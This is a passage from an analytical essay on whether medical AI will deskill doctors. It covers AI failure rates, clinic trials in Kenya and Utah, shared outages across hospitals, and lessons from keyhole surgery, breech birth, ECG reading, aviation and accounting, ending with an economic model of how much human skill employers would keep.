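A related problem is that an AI system can have an excellent overall failure rate even if it fails mostly for a small group, such as 2 percent of patients. Epstein included 20 questions on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, where the rules for vaccines and subsidies often differ. The models did no worse on these overall, but some of their wrong answers gave the rule for the general population, an outdated rule or another country's rule. In 2019, Sparrow and Hatherley raised a similar concern about skin cancer software trained almost entirely on images of fair-skinned people.

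An AI system can also get a case right one day and wrong the next. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which gives AI agents tasks in electronic health records, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 46.3 percent of the tasks on a single attempt but only 28.0 percent on all three attempts, so about four in ten of its successes were on tasks it also failed at least once. Margondai and colleagues describe a similar gap in software work, where the tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time are about a quarter as long as those it can complete half the time.

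The steepest improvement is in everyday use. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71 percent in two months. If all kinds of failures in clinics fell by as much, patients would be safer even if doctors went from catching 70 percent of them to catching none. But monitoring for false statements can easily miss omissions, which make up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found.

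### Results from real clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads clinicians' notes as they type and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. A randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 of the clinics then tested whether patients did better. According to the medical reference service epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not significant. Experts judged more than 90 percent of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and the trial found no serious adverse events linked to the tool.

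The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions without a significant change in short-term outcomes. Treatment failures were so rare that the trial was very unlikely to detect a modest benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, the result is compatible with a range from 0.4 fewer failures per 100 patients to 0.8 more. The real range is wider because the researchers randomised clusters rather than individual patients.

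The tool ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and that model performed far worse than newer ones in *WHBench*. Current systems are probably better than the one in the trial, which supports assumption (C). But developers update models faster than researchers can complete trials, so a hospital buying AI today has to rely on evidence about earlier systems.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE, a Google system that interviewed real patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic and suggested possible diagnoses. People supervised the conversations live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. This result is encouraging, but it can't show how safe AMIE would be without a supervisor, or with one who had never learned to take a patient's history.

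Utah is reducing supervision as AI builds up a record. The state had already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

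This is a sensible way to start with a low-risk treatment, but 500 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. Even if the AI made no mistakes in those 500, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, or about one patient in 170. That may be acceptable for acne cream but not for a blood thinner. Physicians review fewer prescriptions after the 500th patient, so any rare errors take longer to find. The experiments on rare targets also suggest that a physician who has just approved 99 good prescriptions is less alert when checking the hundredth.

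### Will hospitals all use the same AI?

An AI system that fails in one case in a thousand could cause a few bad cases a year at each hospital, at different times, or many bad cases at every hospital on the same day. Sparrow and Hatherley thought the second pattern was a real danger. In *The Promise and Perils of AI in Medicine*, they argue that medicine could come to depend on a single AI system for each task.

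Sparrow and Hatherley start from the duty not to harm patients. If several AI systems can read chest X-rays, a hospital that doesn't choose the most accurate one will harm some patients unnecessarily. Competition also favors the most accurate system, since companies will advertise their accuracy and no hospital wants to be known for using the second-best product. The leading system then gets the most users, learns from their data and extends its lead. They conclude that an incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, while a faulty AI could affect hundreds of thousands. They add that deskilling and automation bias would make doctors slower to notice the fault.

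The duty to choose the best system is only useful if hospitals know which one it is, and in 2026 researchers disagreed even about which type is better. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two specialised tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general chatbots, and the chatbots did better. They did better again in the version *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, which used newer chatbots.

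*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Reviewers had objected that the chatbots' training data might have included the answers to public test questions. The researchers therefore added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, and physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer still preferred the chatbots. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi pointed out that fluent writing may have helped. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection.

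Wu and colleagues also found that specialised tools had the lowest rates of severe error. These results can all be right, because the system that answers short questions most clearly may not be the one that omits the fewest important steps. In Epstein's study, the five best models tested under the same conditions were too close to rank. The ethical argument for using a single system is weak while the best models are this close and their order depends on the test. Some doctors already use several. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is good for looking up a drug dose, but a general model is better for a second opinion on a tricky case.

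However, hospitals may share a system without realising it. Epstein notes that software companies choose which AI model their products run on, and that medical practices rarely find out which. Ten clinics using ten different products could all depend on the same model. Some individual products are also widely used. OpenEvidence estimates that 40 percent of US physicians use its tool.

Sparrow and Hatherley recommend running a second system as a backup, but they point out that connecting even one AI system to a hospital's records and routines is expensive, and that the money could have gone directly to patients. Wu and colleagues tested a cheaper version, having one model review another's advice. Models scored 2.6 points higher, on a combined score out of 100, when they reviewed a different model's advice than when they reviewed their own. So models make partly different mistakes, but the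 small gain suggests that a second AI is far from an independent check.

Doctors and AI also made different mistakes. In a randomised experiment with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those who used AI left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all the AI's suggestions to their own plans, they would have outscored both their actual results and the AI as they had used it. Skilled doctors are still useful as a backup partly because they and the AI fail on different cases.

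### When every hospital fails at once

In a hypothetical region, 100 hospitals each produce ten urgent heart tracings an hour for AI to read. The AI is down 0.1 percent of the time, or just under nine hours a year at each hospital. A regional team of specialists can read 50 tracings an hour by eye.

If the hospitals lose the AI at different times, the team can read every affected tracing, as long as no more than five hospitals are down at once. If all 100 lose it at the same moment, 1,000 tracings arrive each hour and 950 of them have to wait. Outages affect 8,760 tracings a year in both cases, so the failure rate is the same, but the specialists rescue nearly all of them when the outages are spread out and 5 percent when they coincide. The formula for unrescued failures still holds, but the rescue rate now depends on how many hospitals need help at the same time.

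A few years without a shared failure are also weak evidence that one won't happen. A system that breaks down nationwide once every 20 years on average has an almost 80% chance of getting through any given five years without a breakdown. Hospitals that judged the risk by those five years alone would underestimate it and might cut their backup.

Failures of ordinary computer systems have already disrupted many hospitals at once. In May 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England, and Britain's National Audit Office reported an estimate that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. In May 2021 another attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide, and full recovery took about four months. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.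 Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined, though most of the affected services were back within hours.

Such failures can kill patients. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, the economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay matched ransomware attacks on US hospitals with insurance records for older patients. The number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died there, compared with the usual 3.

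AI caused none of these failures, but medical AI runs on the same kinds of networks and computers. A doctor who loses the AI in such an outage may also lose the patient's records, old scans and laboratory results. Studies that switch off only the AI, as the colonoscopy studies did, therefore make outages look easier to handle than they sometimes are. Eric Poon, who is responsible for health information at Duke Health in North Carolina, told a conference, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

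Large outages continued in 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) described a week in which failures hit Microsoft 365, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency, while a network fault grounded flights across the country. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. The week is therefore not evidence that AI makes systems less reliable. But AI can contribute to outages indirectly, because it now finds many security flaws that organisations rush to fix, and hurried fixes can cause breakdowns. The US director of national intelligence gave this explanation for the security agency's outage.

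A silent error shared by all hospitals would be harder to deal with than a shared outage. Suppose an update makes detection software miss one type of flat growth everywhere. Each hospital's detection rate would fall slightly, but comparing hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem because all their rates would have fallen. But a fault repeated in thousands of patients leaves a clearer pattern in the data than the scattered mistakes of thousands of doctors, and a single correction can fix it everywhere. Whether a shared system does more harm than those scattered mistakes therefore depends largely on how quickly someone notices the fault.

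### Does AI need skilled doctors to improve?

Much of the progress described above relied on doctors' judgment. OpenAI says more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and that their comments become the criteria for judging its models. Wu and colleagues needed 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, to rate actions as helpful or harmful. In Kenya, experts had to read the alerts to decide whether they were safe.

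If doctors lost the skill, AI could improve more slowly, because developers would have worse examples to learn from. Worse, it could seem to improve when it hadn't. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 4 percent of cases. If reviewers recognise 80 percent of those errors, they will report an error rate of 3.2 percent. If a later generation of reviewers recognises only 40 percent, they will report 1.6 percent. The reported error rate would halve even though the AI hadn't changed, and hospitals might respond by training doctors even less.

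Good reviewers also have to know when the official answer is wrong. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. The auditor, Krohn-Grimberghe, corrected more than 20 errors in the test's calculators. A recent OpenAI model that had the correct formulas scored 95 to 97 percent, and Krohn-Grimberghe attributed the remaining errors to the answer key. Epstein also had to correct an answer, about rheumatic fever, because the guideline had changed. As AI approaches a perfect score, more of its apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the test, and it takes expertise to tell the two apart.

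Medicine also changes in ways that aren't reflected in old data. When COVID-19 appeared, doctors had to notice that some cases of pneumonia did not fit what they knew. AI trained on earlier records would not have included COVID-19 as a possible diagnosis. Doctors who have always accepted the most likely diagnosis on a list may be slower to say that nothing on the list fits.

Patient outcomes, however, offer a way to check diagnoses without relying on doctors' opinions. Patients recover or get worse, and cancer registries eventually record many of the tumours that doctors missed. Unlike a reviewer's opinion, these outcomes don't depend on whether anyone has kept up their diagnostic skill. But checking diagnoses this way is slow and imprecise. A trial like the Kenyan one would need about 17,000 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering, to have a reasonable chance of detecting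 a fall in treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.6 percent. A national health service could reach that number quickly, but it would still need a comparison group.

When a doctor removes a growth from the bowel, a pathologist can usually determine within days whether it was an adenoma. But the laboratory never receives the growths that both the doctor and the software missed, so its results are much better for detecting false alarms than omissions.

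AI can also check AI. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes panels of language models to judge how harmful medical answers are, because physicians cannot review enough of them. The AI grader that Wu and colleagues built agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another (0.80 compared with 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is strong evidence that AI can take over much of the routine grading. But Wu and colleagues needed 1,410 judgments from three physicians to measure that agreement, and they would need new human judgments to know whether the grader was still accurate for a new disease or treatment.

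Medical records are also becoming a less independent check on AI. Epstein points out that AI already writes much of the medical history that future doctors will read. If a doctor accepts a diagnosis suggested by one AI system and another enters it in the record, a later model may learn from that record as though the doctor had confirmed the diagnosis independently. A wrong diagnosis could then count as evidence that the AI was right. Tissue samples, deaths and return visits to hospital are safer evidence because they don't come from the AI's own output.

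A fairly small group of expert diagnosticians could supply the judgments AI development needs, without every doctor remaining an expert. The tests described here used anywhere from one general practitioner to a few hundred physicians. For now, most of these experts are people who learned to diagnose without AI, and somebody will eventually have to train their replacements. The experts also see only the cases that reach them, so someone in an ordinary clinic still has to suspect that an AI answer is wrong and send it on, unless laboratory results, outcomes data or another AI system has already pointed to an error.

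## What happened when earlier technologies replaced a skill?

No doctor has yet spent a whole career working with AI, so nobody can check the claim against such doctors. Other technologies have replaced skills in medicine, aviation and accounting, some long enough ago that a second generation has trained with the new method. In each case it helps to know whether younger practitioners lost the old skill or never learned it, whether the new method came to fail less often, who still needed the old skill, and what happened to patients or passengers.

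### Keyhole surgery

Until the late 1980s, surgeons removed gallbladders by cutting the abdomen open. In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, the surgeon works through a few small cuts with a camera and long instruments. If inflammation hides the anatomy or bleeding gets out of control, the surgeon has to open the abdomen, which is called conversion. Open surgery is therefore the backup for keyhole surgery, much as a doctor's unaided skill is the backup for AI.

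In *The Rise of Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2020), St John, Caturegli and colleagues used national training records to count the operations that US general surgery residents did. The table gives the average per resident for the four most common of the six operations they studied.

| Operation | Open, 2003–04 | Open, 2018–19 | Keyhole, 2003–04 | Keyhole, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 13 | 8 | 91 | 122 |
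| Appendix removal | 29 | 5 | 18 | 66 |
| Removal of part of the colon | 48 | 35 | 4 | 26 |
| Groin hernia repair | 48 | 46 | 12 | 40 |

Younger surgeons have clearly had less chance to learn some open operations, especially on the appendix. Across all six operations, open cases fell from 144 to 98 per resident, while keyhole cases rose from 133 to 280. Later residents therefore did more of these operations overall, and gained skill in keyhole surgery as they lost skill in open surgery. They also kept some related practice, since a surgeon who has removed only eight gallbladders through an open cut has still opened the abdomen for 35 colon operations.

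These counts of operations don't show how well anyone did them. St John and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many open operations a surgeon needs. They call for a required minimum, which the US accrediting body had not set for open operations, though it requires at least 100 basic and 75 complex keyhole operations.

Skill in open surgery disappeared at different speeds in different places. *Impact of a Simulated Laparoscopic Training Program* describes a three-year surgical residency whose 2012 to 2015 graduates averaged 91 open appendix operations and 25 open gallbladder operations. American residents averaged ten open appendix operations at about that time. Surgeons of the same generation can therefore have different skills, depending on the hospital where they trained.

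Other open skills have also declined. According to *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education ACGME Surgery Resident Operative Logs* (2019), blood vessel operations fell from 148 per US general surgery resident in the late 1990s to 107 in the most recent years of the study. MDedge's *Vascular training for general surgery residents continues downward trend* reports a significant fall in open operations on arteries. John Potts and James Valentine, the surgeons who did that analysis, think every general surgeon needs basic skills in vessel surgery, but say that training programmes can no longer rely on operations alone to teach them.

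### Did the gap close as the technology advanced?

The surgeon Nabil Chehade, now an executive at the MetroHealth System, once feared that younger colleagues would not know how to open an abdomen when a keyhole operation went wrong. At the conference that Tanner reported on in November 2026, he said that 15 or 20 years later "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now deal with many of the complications without doing so. This is Sparrow and Hatherley's argument applied to surgery. In Chehade's account, the younger generation never gained the skill, and it stopped mattering because the new method improved.

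For planned gallbladder operations, some of the figures support him. *A four-year analysis of the predictors of overnight stay* (2026) covers day-case patients at two UK centres, where surgeons switched from keyhole to open surgery in 14 operations, or 1.5 percent. But surgeons expect to send day-case patients home the same day, so few of these operations are difficult. *Intra-operative gallbladder scoring predicts conversion of laparoscopic to open cholecystectomy* (2019) covers 504 patients of 55 surgeons in 16 countries. These surgeons still had to open the belly in 7.5 percent of the planned operations and 22.4 percent of the emergencies.

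The published rates don't show steady progress either. Singh and Ohri (2005) reported in *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* that a single centre in Ludhiana, India, had converted only 0.36 percent of 6,147 operations to open surgery between 1993 and 2004, a small fraction of the international rate published 14 years later. Patients and surgeons evidently differ so much between hospitals that we can learn little about change over time by comparing separate studies.

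Nassar, El Zanati and colleagues (2021) avoid part of this problem in *Open conversion in laparoscopic cholecystectomy and bile duct exploration*, which analyses 5,738 keyhole gallbladder operations by a single surgeon. They concluded that specialising in this kind of surgery safely reduced conversions to open surgery. So Chehade may be right that the need for open surgery shrank, but better technology is only part of the reason, because some hospitals also sent these operations to surgeons who did a great many of them.

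A conversion rate may also be low because surgeons who aren't confident at open surgery press on with the keyhole operation when it would be safer to stop. *Open conversion for laparoscopically difficult cholecystectomy is still a valid solution* (Mannino, Toro and colleagues, 2019) describes the balance between young surgeons' lack of open training and the risk of persisting as an unresolved problem. Reluctance to open the abdomen and better keyhole technique both lower the conversion rate, so telling them apart requires data on injuries and complications.

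Outcomes after conversion to open surgery are poor, but they don't show whether lost skill is to blame. In the UK day-case study, every converted patient had an unplanned hospital admission, and their operations averaged 159 minutes, compared with 79 for the others. The 2025 review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that difficult open operations injure the bile duct more often than routine keyhole ones do. But surgeons convert the hardest cases, and the review notes that a difficult gallbladder is still difficult once the abdomen is open, so even a surgeon with all the old skills would have worse results in these patients.

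Keyhole surgery looks safer than it is when a study leaves out patients whose operations had to be converted to open surgery. Thompson and Benger (2000), in *Cholecystectomy, Conversion and Complications*, compared successive groups of patients at a hospital in Bristol. Complications followed 6 percent of open operations and apparently only 3.1 percent of keyhole ones, but the second figure excluded complications in converted cases. A comparison of doctors who use AI with doctors who don't would likewise have to include the cases where the AI failed.

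The review states that current training programmes no longer allow young surgeons to reach their predecessors' skill at open gallbladder surgery. It advises them to call a more experienced colleague, which works only while such colleagues are still practising. A surgeon who finished training at 33 in 1990, as keyhole surgery was arriving, turned 69 in 2026. Chehade's 15 or 20 years of reassuring experience came while surgeons trained in open surgery were still working nearby, so it can't show how well the next 20 years will go. Younger surgeons will also get little practice on the job. At the UK study's rate, a surgeon who does 100 planned operations a year converts one or two to open surgery.

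The clearest evidence of harm comes from the period when doctors were still learning the new technology. Fletcher and colleagues found in 1999 that injuries during gallbladder removal had roughly doubled in Western Australia after keyhole surgery arrived. Those surgeons still had the old skill, but more of their patients were injured while they learned the new one.

### Breech birth, where the old skill is still needed

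About one baby in 25 is still in the breech position, bottom or feet first, at the end of pregnancy. Delivering such a baby vaginally takes special manoeuvres, because the head comes last and can get stuck. The alternative is a planned caesarean, an operation most obstetricians do every week.

The Term Breech Trial, led by the obstetrician Mary Hannah and published in 2000, randomly assigned 2,088 women carrying breech babies in 26 countries to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth. The baby died or was seriously ill in 1.6 percent of the planned caesarean group and 5.0 percent of the planned vaginal birth group. In the Netherlands, Rietberg and colleagues (2005) found that the caesarean rate for breech babies at term rose from 50 to 80 percent within two months of the trial's publication.

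The increase in caesareans made breech births safer for babies. Vlemmix and colleagues (2014) found that among 58,320 Dutch breech births at term between 1999 and 2007, deaths around the time of birth fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per thousand. They estimated that preventing one death took 338 extra caesareans, each of which carried risks for the mother and her later pregnancies.

A few women still chose to deliver breech babies vaginally, and others arrived at hospital too far into labour for an operation. Both groups needed doctors with the old skill. In the Dutch figures, deaths among planned vaginal breech births stayed about level, at 1.7 and then 1.6 per thousand. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figures stop in 2007, when most senior obstetricians still had breech training from before the trial. Doctors had also become more selective about which women should attempt a vaginal birth, and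 the easier cases could have hidden some loss of skill.

A later follow-up of some of the trial's children at age two found no significant difference between the groups in deaths and developmental delay combined, which weakened the case for always performing a caesarean. In 2006 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists relaxed its earlier advice and accepted vaginal birth for some women under experienced doctors. But it expected most physicians to go on preferring caesareans, because so few still had the expertise. Within six years, the loss of the skill had made the switch to caesareans hard to reverse, even though many people who had the skill were still working.

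American training figures suggest that related skills are still shrinking. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* found that between 2018 and 2024 residents did fewer operative deliveries, in which the doctor helps the baby out with forceps or suction. They also did fewer hysterectomies through an open cut and more by keyhole surgery. The data can't show why, but part of the reason may be that more trainees are sharing the same patients.

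Overall, breech birth fits Sparrow and Hatherley's claim, because far fewer babies died and the profession's loss of skill therefore did less harm than the old practice had done. It contradicts the claim for women who arrive too late for surgery. They still need somebody in the building who can deliver a breech baby, as urgently as they did in 1999, and each year fewer people can do it. An AI outage during an urgent task would leave a patient in the same position.

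### Why doctors still learn to read heart tracings

Computers have helped to interpret electrocardiograms since the 1950s, and the machine now routinely prints a suggested diagnosis at the top of the tracing. Decades of automation have not ended doctors' skill at reading the tracings, and the main reason seems to be that the machines kept making mistakes.

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians, from newly qualified doctors to consultants. Most did not trust the machine's printed readings of heart tracings, calling them "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several said their teachers had told them to ignore the machine. One junior doctor was terrified when the machine labelled a tracing as a major heart attack but the doctor could find no sign of one. A doctor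 who could not read the tracing would not have known to question the label.

This was a small sample of volunteers, and their opinions don't show how well they read tracings. The evidence on accuracy is mediocre. Cook, Oh and Pusic (2020) pooled accuracy tests and found that practising physicians read about 69 percent of tracings correctly and cardiologists about 75 percent. Without a good baseline from before the machines, these figures can't show whether accuracy has declined.

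Telling the clinicians to distrust the computer probably protects them less than they think. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave tracings to 30 American residents. When a wrong computer reading appeared on the page, the residents agreed with it 68 percent of the time. Without the printout, they reached the same wrong conclusion 35 percent of the time.

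The people Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed felt very differently about future AI. Most did not mind whether they could understand how it worked, as long as it was accurate. They expected doctors to stop practising interpretation once a system reliably gave them the answer, and one described fears for juniors "born into that system". A consultant was more relaxed, saying "we always lose skills as technology develops".

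If they are right, the loss starts when software becomes reliable. The skill stayed in the curriculum through seventy years of fairly unreliable software because doctors needed it every day. Software that is right nearly every time would remove that need within a few years. Sparrow and Hatherley's second assumption is that later generations build less skill, and their third is that AI keeps getting more reliable. The second is therefore most likely to come true just as the third does.

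### Airline pilots

Aviation has the longest record of people supervising a very reliable machine. In 1989, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed that accident rates had fallen as automation spread through the cockpit, and that relying on it might have degraded pilots' manual skills.

The best direct test of those skills is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by Casner and colleagues (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

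The sixteen pilots kept the physical technique they had once learned thoroughly, despite years of light use, while their mental skills faded. This pattern is important for medicine because those mental skills are closer to diagnosis than to handling a camera or a scalpel. But sixteen pilots are too few to represent the profession.

Two accidents show how this weakness can matter. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes how one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew, until it could no longer keep the plane stable. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. Unlike the China Airlines crew, these pilots knew at once that something had failed,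 and the aircraft was still flyable. But they put it into a stall, did not recognise the stall and crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

Norman blamed poor design more than automation itself. He argued that if a human first officer had been flying the China Airlines plane, the officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and somebody would have looked for the cause. He also pointed to accidents without automation. In one simulator study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during a landing approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground before the first officer took over properly.

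Norman thought the technology of the 1980s had an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over the work but couldn't handle every abnormality, and he thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. This is an early version of the argument that there is a dangerous middle period. His remedy, better feedback, would help with both kinds of AI failure, but telling a pilot that a wheel has turned too far is easier than telling a doctor that a diagnosis is missing from a list.

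Regulators tried to preserve pilots' manual flying skills. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert about an increase in manual flying errors and asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed. Three years later, government inspectors said the agency could not tell how often pilots did so and had not ensured that airlines trained them well enough to do it. Strauch, a former accident investigator, wrote in a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge that she had recommended occasional manual control in 1983 and that the lack of it had since contributed to an aviation accident.

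Meanwhile, flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of being killed was one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That 39-fold improvement includes any harm from weaker manual skills. In the earlier formula, *f* × (1 − *r*) fell a great deal, even if *r* fell too.

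Aviation's safety record is the strongest historical support for the claim that a lost skill can matter less. Automation is only part of the reason flying became safer, since engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings also improved. Ong, Merle and colleagues, doctors and aviation experts writing in 2026, conclude that automation made flying safer but also created new weaknesses and some misplaced trust.

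Every airline pilot learns to fly by hand in a small aircraft before flying an airliner, and must pass regular simulator tests afterwards. Aviation therefore has no equivalent to a generation of doctors trained with AI, and its record doesn't show what would have happened if airlines had stopped teaching people to fly. Its passengers benefited from both reliable machines and pilots who had built the skill first, so their safety isn't evidence that medicine can manage with the machines alone. Ophthalmology Times, reporting on the work of Ong, Merle and colleagues, mentions mandatory checks of manual flying as a possible model for doctors.

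### Accountants whose software disappeared

Pilots still take off, land and sit tests, but a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade had no such practice. In a 2018 study, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that when the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as Lenharo reports.

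One group of accountants is weak evidence about doctors, but it covers a situation that the colonoscopy studies don't. The accountants' software did the work every time for years, as AI would in a hospital that never switched it off. The accountants also seem to have lost the ability itself, since someone who had only become less attentive could still explain how to do the task.

Removing the software revealed the loss of skill. While the software ran, the work got done, so an ordinary audit of results would have missed the loss.

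Losing the skill probably had milder consequences in bookkeeping than it would in an emergency department. Most bookkeeping can wait while someone looks up the procedure or asks an older colleague, and mistakes can usually be corrected.

### How AI differs from these tools

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note that the fear of "cognitive offloading", in which a tool takes over mental work, has accompanied many technologies. They cite the journalist Nicholas Carr's 2008 article asking whether Google was making people stupid. In medicine, *Cognitive Aids, Artificial Intelligence, and Deskilling in Medicine*, a history published in NEJM AI in 2025, traces the debate back more than a century. According to OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling*, the history finds that every major aid to doctors' thinking provoked the same anxiety. The history still argues that AI's scale and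 speed raise the stakes.

The warnings in the cases above were mostly right that skills would be lost, but they overstated the harm to the average patient. Surgeons did stop learning open appendix operations, and obstetricians did stop learning breech delivery.

The older technologies each took over a narrow task, which left related skills in use. A surgeon who seldom opens an abdomen to remove a gallbladder still does so to operate on the colon. A general-purpose chatbot can suggest the diagnosis, choose the tests and draft the treatment plan for almost any patient, and other software reads the scans. A trainee who uses AI for all of these may have no related task left in which to learn the missing skill. Surgeons also needed more than 100 supervised operations to learn keyhole surgery, whereas asking a chatbot for a diagnosis takes very little training. A trainee may therefore give up one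 skill without gaining another of similar depth.

AI also changes faster than training does. Open appendix surgery declined over about 15 years, and by the end the accrediting body still had no minimum number of open operations. An American student who entered medical school in August 2022 did so before ChatGPT existed and finished the four-year degree after most US physicians had begun using AI. Teachers have little time to find out what such students are failing to learn. The Dutch obstetricians switched even faster, but to an operation they already knew well and whose risks would be much the same the following year. By contrast, an AI model may be replaced within months. But if faster change makes AI reliable sooner, it could also shorten the dangerous middle period.

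Software has interpreted heart tracings for decades, and navigation computers took over some of pilots' reasoning. Rinta-Kahila therefore overstated the novelty of generative AI when he told Lenharo that it is the first technology to automate the faculties of "thinking and interpretation", but he is right that older tools mostly did this in a small area. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024), a theoretical paper, argues that AI assistants could weaken expert judgment and problem solving as well as technique. In one of its examples, a future assistant might suggest which surgical instrument to use and nudge it to the right place.

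Keyhole surgery changed how the surgeon reached the gallbladder, but the surgeon still had to recognise the bile duct and decide when to stop. An AI that advised on when to switch to open surgery would take over the decision that calls for the backup skill. *When technology advances faster than competence* (da Silva, Cordioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case in obstetrics, in which a trainee puts off forming a judgment until the computer's risk score arrives, because the system has usually worked well enough. The paper is an essay without data, and nobody has measured how common the habit is. But a surgeon who has never learned an open operation generally knows it and can send for someone who has, whereas a doctor who has never learned to judge a patient's risk alone may not realise that the score is wrong, and so has no reason to call for help.

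## How much skill would employers pay to keep as AI improves?

How skilled later cohorts of doctors are depends partly on people's choices. A hospital chooses whether its detection software stays on for every colonoscopy, a training programme chooses how many cases its trainees do unaided, and a trainee chooses whether to write down a diagnosis before asking a chatbot. Unaided practice takes extra time or lowers accuracy now, and any benefit comes later. If everyone weighed these drawbacks and benefits correctly, doctors would lose a skill only once it was no longer worth keeping, and the loss that Sparrow and Hatherley predicted would be no cause for worry.

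Economists have modelled this choice in several ways since 2025. None of their models follows real doctors through a career, so their numbers are only illustrative. The models still help show which costs an employer has reason to count and which it can ignore.

### What a backup is worth

Singh and colleagues model an employer with a worker and an AI system over two periods. The worker alone completes a share *s* of the tasks correctly. The AI completes a share *α* correctly when it works. It fails with probability *π*, and the worker then takes over. Everyone can see these failures, so they are closer to outages than to silent errors.

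The employer chooses "engagement", *h*, the share of the work that goes through the worker while the AI is running, from 0 (the AI does everything) to 1. Output is *α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*), where *δ* measures how much the worker's involvement affects the result. If the worker is less accurate than the AI, more engagement lowers output. For example, if a radiologist reads 70 percent of scans correctly (*s* = 0.7), the AI reads 90 percent correctly (*α* = 0.9), and *δ* is 0.5, full engagement lowers the combined accuracy from 90 to 80 percent.

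An employer that cared only about today would leave such a radiologist out. The reason to accept worse results now is that the radiologist's skill next period depends on practice this period. In the model, learning adds *φhπ* to skill and disuse subtracts *γ*(1 − *h*), with both multiplied by the same factor, (1 − *π*)(*α* − *s*). Here *φ* is the rate of learning and *γ* the rate of forgetting. Skill stays level when *φhπ* = *γ*(1 − *h*), which rearranges to

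*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

The table uses the rates from one of their examples, *γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5. The last column shows the value of an extra unit of skill as a backup, which is proportional to how often the AI fails.

| AI failure rate (*π*) | Engagement needed to keep skill level | Value of skill as a backup (top row = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 100 |
| 35% | 63% | 78 |
| 10% | 86% | 22 |
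| 5% | 92% | 11 |
| 1% | 98% | 2 |

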